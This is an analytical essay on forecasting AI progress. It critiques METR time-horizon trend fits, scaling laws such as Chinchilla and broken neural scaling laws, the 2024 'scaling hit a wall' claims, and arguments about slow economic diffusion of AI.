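### The sigmoid with a bend in June 2025

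In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had fitted a line to the logarithms of the horizons, but they fitted their curve to the horizons themselves. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025. The mean squared error was 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

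The numbers do not show that a sigmoid is the better shape. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to minimise the squared error in minutes, whereas METR fitted its line to minimise the squared error in logarithms, so comparing errors in minutes favours the sigmoid. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two, and both errors are measured on the same data used for fitting. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all of this and call the comparison unfair.

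Their own results show how much the fitting method matters. They fitted a more flexible exponential model, which includes METR's simple exponential as a special case and so should be able to match it. But its error was 2,875, more than eight times as high as the simple exponential's, because they had fitted it to the pass rates on individual tasks.

Squared error in minutes also depends almost entirely on the newest models. Suppose a curve is 10% too high for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 173 minutes, and ten times too high for GPT-3, which had a horizon of nine seconds. The first miss is about 17 minutes and adds 299 to the sum of squares, while the second is 1.35 minutes and adds 1.8. The 10% error therefore counts over 150 times as much as the tenfold error. If the errors are measured in logarithms instead, the tenfold error counts almost 600 times as much as the 10% error.

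Fitting the logarithm of the horizon suits this data better than fitting the horizon in minutes, because the uncertainty in a horizon grows with the horizon. METR's original 95% interval was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5, a factor of about four in each case. A fit in minutes treats the two measurements as equally precise, so the models with the widest intervals in minutes influence it most.

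Still, the data gave the sigmoid some support. The horizon rose by 44 minutes in the 16 weeks from o3 to GPT-5, and then by 35 minutes in the 15 weeks from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Growth in minutes per week had stopped increasing, as happens around an inflection point. But that pattern depended on three noisy estimates, and a later one didn't fit it. On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, but the model isn't among the 15.

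### Two technologies multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a bend. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning ability that developers have trained into models since OpenAI's o1 in 2024:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow their own sigmoid over time, and the γs are constants. On this account, base models improved exponentially and then began to level off, but reasoning was added in time to keep the total growing. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

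They support this with a theorem about a simplified version, in which k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together. Early on, every sigmoid is close to an exponential, so the product grows exponentially at k times the rate of one. Each time a sigmoid passes its inflection point, it stops adding much to the growth rate, so that multiple falls to roughly k − 1, then k − 2, and so on. After the last inflection point, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

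The theorem is correct, but the plateau follows from assuming that every technology has a ceiling and that no new ones arrive. The theorem's simplified model also fits METR's data awkwardly, because its percentage growth rate can only fall, whereas METR estimates that growth since 2024 has been well above the long-run rate. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted avoids this problem because the "1 +" in its formula lets reasoning add growth when it arrives, but that makes it a slightly different model from the one in the theorem.

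In Ge and colleagues' model, progress will plateau unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they leave it to others to judge whether one is coming. This is another stacked S-curve story. As in other versions, if AI keeps improving, they can say that a new breakthrough arrived. But their version is much easier to test than most because they name the two technologies and date both inflections.

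They also say they aim only to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say that data alone can't rule out either shape. This is in tension with the abstract's claim that the data does not support exponential growth. The later version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. If the data can't distinguish the two shapes, it can't show that growth isn't exponential. METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to the trend, because early fits are so unstable.

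### What the next models refuted

Eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

The sigmoid's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection. METR's estimates on either side of the June 2025 inflection were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, so the fitted curve must level off at roughly 200 minutes, which is less than a third of twelve hours.

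Ge and colleagues used horizons from the old task suite, while METR measured Opus 4.6 on the new one, which complicates the comparison. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR switched suites. If the sigmoid's ceiling rose by the same proportion, it would be about 5.2 hours, almost exactly the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 alone was therefore strong evidence against the sigmoid, but a defender of the curve could have blamed the new tasks. That defense is much harder to make after Mythos Preview, because even the bottom of its interval is well above the adjusted ceiling.

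The claim that the horizon had its inflection in June 2025 was false. Starting from GPT-5's revised horizon of 214 minutes, METR's original trend line, which doubles every 196 days, gives about 8.4 hours for April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That is just below the bottom of the interval. Both curves were too low, and the faster trend since 2023 was more accurate than either.

The two-component model's projection stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and flattens only afterwards. Once both sigmoids pass their inflection points, each factor can at most double, so the horizon can rise less than fourfold after June 2026. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from GPT-5's original horizon gives about seven hours for that month, so the model's limit is below about 27 hours. A horizon of a working week for GPT-6 Astra would exceed that limit. But METR measured Astra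 on yet another suite, and a rise like GPT-5's 55% would lift the limit to about 42 hours. The model looks wrong, but the evidence against it is weaker than the evidence against the simple sigmoid.

These results don't refute the argument that forecasts from METR's chart were fragile. That argument was about what anyone could infer from 15 AI models in early 2026, and the failure of the seven-month line gives it some support. Ge and colleagues wanted the forecasting models to be judged on later data, and their sigmoid did worse by that standard.

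### Whether the exponential is built in

*How to game the METR plot* (2025), by the LessWrong user shash42, makes a different criticism, that METR's method would produce an exponential trend almost regardless of how AI progressed. METR fits a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length and mainly adds models that it expects to push the frontier. As a result, shash42 argued, a new model that solves one more task will nearly always continue the exponential trend. As evidence, shash42 recovered the same trend from each model's overall score, without using data on which tasks the model had solved.

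A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that the logistic curve isn't responsible for the exponential trend. Replacing it with a deliberately crude alternative still gave an exponential trend. The employee said this happens because the tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of human time, and models' scores on them have been rising at a roughly constant rate. Another reader estimated success rates near each task length without assuming any overall curve, and got a similar trend with wider intervals.

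The arithmetic behind the reply starts with the roughly 17 doublings between one second and 30 hours. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling of the horizon would add about six percentage points to a model's score. This roughly matches the real figures. According to a commenter on the post, o3 scored 66%, GPT-5 70% and Opus 4.5 75%. Their original horizons were 94, 138 and 289 minutes, so the nine-point gain from o3 to Opus 4.5 corresponded to 1.6 doublings, or just under six points per doubling.

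The exponential isn't a tautology, because the horizon would have stalled if scores had stalled for six months. shash42 later agreed that the choice of logistic curve probably doesn't matter. But the same progress can look very different on the two scales. Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the horizon tripled while the score rose by nine points. To prefer the horizon as a description of that progress, we have to accept that going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten hours to twenty.

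shash42's other complaint has held up better. Only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, the range that leading models crossed in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours but failed every task of two to four hours, and the fitted curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. There were only six tasks in the longer group, mostly cybersecurity contests. shash42 suspected that Anthropic had avoided training on such material for safety reasons. If so, a company's policy on hacking had lowered its model's position on a chart of general progress.

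### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so that each doubling of time adds the same amount of difficulty. The paper reanalyses METR's results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, replacing the straight line with a flexible curve that has the same shape for every system.

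The curve was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian tested the two approaches on tasks they had held back, and theirs gave better predictions on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement was for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era.

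So rapid growth on the chart through the flat region might reflect only a modest gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, though, and note that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. They also calculated each system's ability directly from its results on every task, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of the length of task an AI can do.

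### Why the doubling time is sturdier than the horizons

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, but these times are very rough. In a research note for METR, Alexander Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of four. By January 2026, people had successfully timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

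ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how this uncertainty affects the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons varied much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%.

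Multiplying every horizon by the same number c adds ln c to every point on the logarithmic chart, which moves the line up or down but doesn't change its slope. An error changes the doubling time only if it affects short and long tasks differently. ErnestScribbler describes one such error that the public data can't rule out. Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they should. The true horizon would then have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

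This robustness applies to a fixed set of tasks. When METR changed its task suite in January, the doubling time since 2023 shortened by about 20%, more than it did under any of ErnestScribbler's variations. Barry also thinks the choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty.

Errors in the level have little effect on most arguments about the trend, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or between four and five months of progress at recent rates. They matter a great deal to anyone who takes a horizon of 12 hours literally, as a measure of what an AI can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work inside AI companies are far shorter than METR's benchmark suggests.

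### When the tasks run out

By early 2026, leading models had nearly saturated METR's task suite. According to Cotra, who works at METR, the dataset had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. No task was longer than 30 hours. Because the model reliably failed so few tasks, the fitted curve depended heavily on its results on the other tasks.

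Barry found that Opus 4.6's occasional failures on very short tasks made the fitted curve shallower, which lengthened the model's 50% horizon. When Barry changed the data so that the model passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Other reasonable curves lowered the horizon by up to 35%, and leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of these alternatives gave horizons within METR's interval, but only because the interval was so wide.

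The range from 5.3 to 66 hours covers 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the rate since 2023, so the estimate for Opus 4.6 alone could hardly show whether the trend was months ahead or months behind. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the models attempt the same tasks and their estimates share many of the same errors. But the uncertainty gets worse as models improve. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, the length METR reported for Mythos Preview. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so a halt in AI progress that month would have been hard to detect with the old suite.

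METR's November suite added longer tasks, which restored some room to measure stronger models, and open-ended tasks that require judgement. Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models were asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

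Longer tasks may bring back the problem that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. They see no reason for difficulty to keep rising in a straight line beyond the range of the old suite. If difficulty stays flat between, say, 40 and 200 hours, the horizon could shoot up after a small gain in ability. If difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could level off while models keep improving at the same rate, and someone fitting a sigmoid would find an inflection point caused by the tasks.

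## What scaling laws predict and what they leave open

METR's chart plots ability against the date, so it can't show what caused the progress. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that link a language model's prediction error to its size, training data or training compute, rather than to the date. They give exact forecasts for training runs that nobody has done yet, but they forecast only error, and most people who cite the laws care about abilities.

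### How little the error falls

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The standard formula for the loss at the end of pre-training comes from DeepMind, in Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

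L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited training. A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from many smaller runs. Training takes about 6ND operations.

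DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Chinchilla Scaling* (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, b = 0.3658), the terms for parameters and tokens are each about 0.08, and the predicted loss is 1.974. Ten times the compute is enough to train a model with about 3.2 times as many parameters on 3.2 times as many tokens. Both terms then fall to about 0.05, and the predicted loss to 1.921.

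Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 2.7%. The model's uncertainty about the next token falls from the equivalent of choosing among 7.2 equally likely tokens to choosing among 6.8. The reducible loss, which is the part above E, falls by about a third, and halving it would take roughly 50 times the compute. The formula doesn't measure how much a 2.7% improvement matters in practice.

### From lower error to new abilities

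Inferring the strong scaling hypothesis, which is about abilities, from the weak one, which is about error, requires an auxiliary assumption that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the compression hypothesis. It holds that a model has to summarise the regularities in text to predict it well, and that the best summary is a model of whatever produced the text. That may well be true, but even a perfect fit between compute and loss wouldn't test it.

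In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the paper that made the laws famous, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out whether lower loss led to better performance on language tasks. They added that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability. Later users of the laws have often been less careful. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), people often attribute the recent gains in AI capabilities to the scaling laws.

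In December 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote *Will scaling work?*, a debate between an invented believer and sceptic. The believer points out that loss has followed its curve precisely over millionfold increases in compute, and concludes that a similar increase would probably produce models able to speed up AI research. The believer also cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report as showing that OpenAI could predict the model's "performance" from models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, but in the report that figure applies only to loss. The sceptic replies that nobody directly cares about next-token prediction, so the believer has to argue from benchmarks instead.

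### Correction or accommodation

The fitted law has changed a lot since 2020. Kaplan and colleagues' version had no E, so ten times the compute cut the loss by 11% at any scale. They knew this couldn't continue, since text is partly unpredictable. They calculated that their formulas would contradict each other at around 9 × 10²³ operations, where the loss predicted from compute would fall below what the amount of training data allowed. They conjectured that language models might reach their maximum performance there, but warned that the location was uncertain by a factor of ten either way.

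This limit was admirably specific, and models soon approached it. Two years later, DeepMind had trained Chinchilla and an older model, Gopher, each with about two-thirds of that compute. If Greenblatt's guess about Claude Mythos Preview is right, leading models have since used about a thousand times as much, with no sign that performance has reached a maximum.

The main mistake was in how to divide compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the difference partly to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how much the model's parameters are adjusted as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made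 training on less data look worse than it was.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as many tokens with the same compute. The older rule predicted that Chinchilla would do worse, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the subjects. The new rule also removes most of the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had found, because the data now grows fast enough to keep up with the compute.

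Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in one of the three methods behind the Chinchilla law. They recovered 240 data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original constants fitted these points badly, and the confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. Rounding the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the formula's data term by about 13% at a typical dataset size. The original researchers confirmed that the fitting software had also stopped too early. The faulty constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected ones gave about 20, which matches the other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself.

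These were corrections rather than accommodations, because the first led to a prediction that could have failed, and the second identified mistakes that the original team could check and added nothing to the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and found that its practical advice held up.

But the constants matter a lot for testing the law. The original, unrounded constants give Chinchilla a loss of 1.921, the same loss that the corrected constants give for a model with ten times its compute. If the loss stopped falling, somebody could also refit the formula with a higher E and report that the rest of the loss still followed a power law. Unless its supporters commit to the constants before the run, the weak hypothesis is less falsifiable than Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think.

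### Formulas that fit more and rule out less

Some loss and accuracy curves do bend, so researchers have proposed formulas that can bend with them. The best known is the broken neural scaling law. With one break, it is

y = E + Q·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error, x is the resource being scaled up, d is where the break occurs, c₁ is the change in slope and f controls how gradual the change is. Without breaks the formula has three constants, and each break adds three more, so a curve with three breaks has twelve. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) acknowledges that with enough breaks such a formula can fit any smooth curve in one variable. A claim that progress follows *some* broken scaling law therefore rules out almost nothing.

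The paper's defence is that a few breaks are usually enough and that the fitted curves extrapolate accurately. That is the right kind of defence, since a curve with a fixed number of breaks can miss the next data point. But it doesn't help with a break that lies beyond the data, because early data can't reveal it, just as they can't reveal the ceiling of an S-curve. Suppose a break cuts the exponent from 0.18 to 0.08, with f = 0.5. A tenth of the way to the break, the reducible error is only 0.05% higher than it would be without the break, which is too small a difference to detect in any experiment. At ten times the scale of the break, the error is 26% higher.

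The standard formula, with its five constants, constrains extrapolations less than its users tend to assume. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for different sets of constants that fit the same runs almost equally well. On synthetic data, they extrapolated two fits within 1% of the best possible one to 300 times the largest run, and the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75. On four sets of real runs, the estimates differed by factors of 14 to 146, partly because the usual fitting procedure did not find the best fit. Predictions of the loss differ much less, because large changes in compute have little effect on it.

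*Meta Models* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on Delphi, a series of models that the open-source Marin project trained to a single recipe. It fitted the formula to 81 small runs and used it to forecast seven larger ones with up to 333 times as much compute. Those forecasts were wrong by 0.149 on average. The Delphi team's own earlier forecast was wrong by only 0.018, so the runs were predictable, even though fitting the standard formula in the standard way didn't predict them.

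*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Marin team also announced a forecast loss of 2.252 before training a model with 129 billion parameters, and that the finished model's loss was lower. A lower loss means a better model, but the difference is still a forecasting error. Whether the scaling law passed the test depends on how large an error the team had agreed to count as a failure.

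### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known forecast from a scaling law is the one Patel's believer misdescribed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a power law with an irreducible term to small models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal OpenAI code that wasn't in the training data, and the prediction was very accurate.

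If the reducible loss fell at the rate in the Chinchilla example, it would have dropped about fivefold over that range, so a small error in the exponent would have made the prediction clearly wrong. The result is therefore strong evidence that loss was predictable for OpenAI's methods at that scale.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's programming ability. Before training ended, it registered predictions of GPT-4's pass rates on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

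This goes somewhat beyond the weak hypothesis, but OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The method works only on problems that small models solve at least occasionally, since otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. It could therefore forecast how much more reliable an existing ability would become, but not when a new one would appear, which is what the strong hypothesis is about. Because OpenAI published the forecasts only with the results, outsiders can't tell whether it had made others that failed.

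### Predicting abilities from loss since 2025

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others it got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear pattern. Even changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better for the same task.

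Some of this irregularity comes from the measurements. One task looked trendless in one set of models only because their losses covered too narrow a range. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also cite work on GPT models in which sudden gains in arithmetic disappeared once researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that better metrics don't remove all of the irregularity. It also reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities, even if their size and design differ, as long as they learned from the same data. This condition seriously limits forecasts about AI companies, which keep changing their data.

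Performance is hardest to predict on tasks where every small model scores close to zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made such problems easier in small steps, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution, so that even weak models got some right. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had much the same effect as more compute. They fitted one curve to both help and compute, then set the help to zero to predict accuracy on the original problems.

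The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. A standard scaling law fitted to models with at most a thousandth of its compute gave a forecast 13 points too low, while the hinted law's forecast was within 3 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

Abilities that look unpredictable from raw scores can sometimes be predicted, which weakens the case that the strong hypothesis is untestable in principle. But the 3-point result relied on help from a stronger model with access to the solution, so this version can't be used on unsolved problems. The researchers were also forecasting a model that already existed. For forecasts about future models, the better precedent is *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), which preregistered its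 predictions and found that they held up reasonably well for models released afterwards.

### What "scaling has hit a wall" meant

In late 2024, The Information and Bloomberg reported that new base models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had brought disappointing gains. Many people concluded that scaling had hit a wall. They could have meant any of several things, and a different observation would refute each one:

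| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Loss no longer follows the power law | A larger run whose loss matches a forecast from a law fitted beforehand |
| Loss keeps falling, but abilities don't improve | A larger pre-trained model that beats a smaller one on real tasks, with the same data and post-training |
| Abilities improve, but too slowly to justify the cost | A larger pre-training run that improves a model more than spending the same money in other ways |
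| Developers have run out of good text | A lower loss than the available text was supposed to allow |
| AI has stopped improving altogether | Clear gains on a fixed set of tasks, by any method |

The last claim was false. On a single METR task suite, the estimated time horizon more than tripled in the six months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6.

Nobody outside the companies can settle the first claim at the largest scales, because the companies don't publish the loss curves of their leading models. The Delphi and Marin runs show that loss was still predictable at 10²³ operations, but that is perhaps a ten-thousandth of the compute behind Mythos Preview. The Delphi models count against the second claim, at least at their scale, because they scored almost nothing on GSM8K until 10²² operations and then reached 25.9% with ten times more compute. GPT-6 Astra is a poor test of the second claim because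 OpenAI changed the pre-training and the reinforcement learning together.

The claim about cost was probably right for about a year, around the time of GPT-5. OpenAI's return to larger runs for GPT-6 Astra shows that the company thought they were worth paying for, but it doesn't prove that the extra pre-training was good value.

The claim about text has some support in the Chinchilla formula. If D stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, making the model infinitely large would lower Chinchilla's loss by only 0.08. But this limit depends on the training method. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues kept the data fixed and used 30 times the usual weight decay, a technique that discourages memorising training data. Loss then kept falling along a power law as the models grew, whereas standard methods had led to overfitting. The loss was still approaching a floor, so better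 methods can delay a data shortage but not prevent it.

### When a new kind of scaling is a rescue

When reports in late 2024 suggested that progress from pre-training was slowing, believers in scaling replied that developers could still scale up reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses while answering. Sceptics could reasonably suspect that believers were protecting their claim by switching to a new curve just as the old one flattened.

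The idea predated the dispute, however. In December 2023, Patel's believer argued that reinforcement learning would become practical once models got the right answer at least occasionally, because developers could then reward the one success in a hundred and make it more common. The sceptic answered that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could add to a model's underlying abilities, and that without it or synthetic data, developers could not overcome the shortage of text. So they disagreed in advance about something observable. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, before the reports about the wall, and reasoning models have improved a great deal since. Patel's believer was right about this, although the prediction didn't specify when the improvement would come or how large it would be.

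The Chinchilla formula has terms for parameters and training tokens but none for reinforcement learning or time spent answering, so the success of reasoning models doesn't show that the formula still holds. If pre-training loss had flattened, better reasoning models would not have made the formula correct. They support the broader claim that developers can keep turning compute into ability, which needs its own formulas.

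*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) defines a test-time scaling law as the relation between a model's success rate on a benchmark and the number of independent attempts it gets. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, that chance is about 10% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. When p is zero, extra attempts don't help. Extra attempts are much more useful if something can pick out the correct answer, as a proof checker can in mathematics.

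This suggests that the new kind of scaling should work better in some fields than in others, and some evidence supports this. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the accuracy developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute has been mostly stable over time, except in mathematical reasoning, where it has kept rising.

Whether the reply is a prediction or a rescue therefore depends on what its supporters commit to. "Ten times as much reinforcement learning, on the same base model, will halve the failure rate on these tasks by the end of 2027" is a prediction, because an unchanged failure rate would refute it. If supporters accepted that result but pointed to whatever other method had worked in the meantime and called that scaling too, they would be rescuing the claim.

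## "It is still early" and other claims without a date

Four claims come up in almost every argument about AI progress. Optimists say that it is still early and that the next model will fix whatever the current one gets wrong. Sceptics say that AI will need a new paradigm, meaning a fundamentally different method, and that current AI isn't real intelligence. None of these claims includes a date or a level of performance, so, like "growth will eventually slow", they are compatible with almost any result. Each has a stronger, testable version.

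### "We are early"

In October 2024, Google reported that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI* (McKenna, 2024) reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai described this as just the start. *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the share rose to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Pichai was right, but a share stuck at 30% wouldn't have proved him wrong, because his claim had no date by which the share should rise.

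The security researcher Carlini (2025) was more careful in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*. Carlini thought that "maybe we're just getting started with this whole language model thing", but that progress might also plateau. Carlini added that the first possibility would look much less likely if nobody showed within a year or two how to train the next generation of models on the current generation's outputs.

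The best argument for "it is still early" is that new technologies spread slowly. A technology can work well for decades before it changes the economy, because people first have to reorganise their work around it. Electric motors are the standard example. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half around 1919, and manufacturing productivity rose sharply in the 1920s.

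In 1990, the economic historian Paul David explained the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine drove every machine through overhead shafts and belts. Many owners replaced the engine with one big electric motor but kept the shafts, and this switch changed little. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. That often required a new building, so many owners waited until the old one wore out.

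The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later described a related statistical effect called the productivity J-curve. Suppose that 100 people make 100 units a day, and their firm moves ten of them to redesigning the work around a new technology. Output falls to 90. Statisticians count the units but not the redesign, so they record a 10% fall in productivity. When the redesign is finished, all 100 people return to production and make 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third, although the improvement since before the redesign is only 20%.

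### When "no effect yet" is evidence

Suppose one economist expects AI to raise productivity a lot after a ten-year delay, and another expects it never to do much. If both think there is a 90% chance of no visible effect in 2026, the likelihood ratio for that result is 1, so a flat year favors neither the J-curve nor the view that AI is overrated.

The two economists do disagree about other measurements:

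- **Spending on reorganisation.** The J-curve needs firms to put a lot of time and money into retraining and redesign. If they are only buying subscriptions, there is no hidden investment to pay off later.
- **Time since adoption.** On the J-curve, firms that adopted AI three years ago should be gaining more than they did in their first year. If the effect is simply small, their gains should stay small.
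- **Depth of adoption.** Firms that reorganised should eventually pull ahead of similar firms that bought the same tools and changed nothing else.

The last two comparisons need care, because well-run firms may adopt AI earlier and would have done better anyway.

The best-known case for slow diffusion is the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with adoption slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Language models are a method, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals making simple apps with it are early adopters. Each stage can take much longer than the one before, and tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful.

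This is easier to refute than "we are early", because it rules out an AI-driven transformation of the economy within a few years. But slow change would fit it whether AI's eventual effect is large or small. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) also holds that nobody can predict a technology's social effects from the technology alone. That is reasonable, but it limits how specific their forecasts can be.

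Dwarkesh Patel thinks people use diffusion as an excuse. In his early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he argued that an AI should be easier to take on than a new employee, since it can read a company's files in minutes and firms can copy one that works. Firms hire people despite the trouble, so if they aren't hiring AI, perhaps it can't do the job. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that large companies have to get new tools through legal, security and budget approval. He predicted that once AI amounts to a "country of geniuses in a data center", trillions of dollars in revenue should follow within one or two years, or five at a stretch. That is testable, but the period starts only when people agree that AI has reached that level, and Amodei said everyone in Washington would know when it had.

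### What software shows in 2026

Software is the best place to look for an effect because programmers have adopted AI so quickly. AI agents started over 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). That is hard to call slow diffusion, although Narayanan and Kapoor could say that it is only early adoption and that adaptation will take longer.

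The gains are smaller than one might expect from the adoption figures. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and estimated AI's effect from differences in when they adopted it. Coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output rose by less. With agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more changes back for revision.

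This looks a lot like a factory attaching an electric motor to its old shafts. Agents are too new for anyone to know which view the bottleneck supports. It would support the J-curve if it eased as firms redesigned their reviews, and the small-effect view if firms that had used agents for years still had it.

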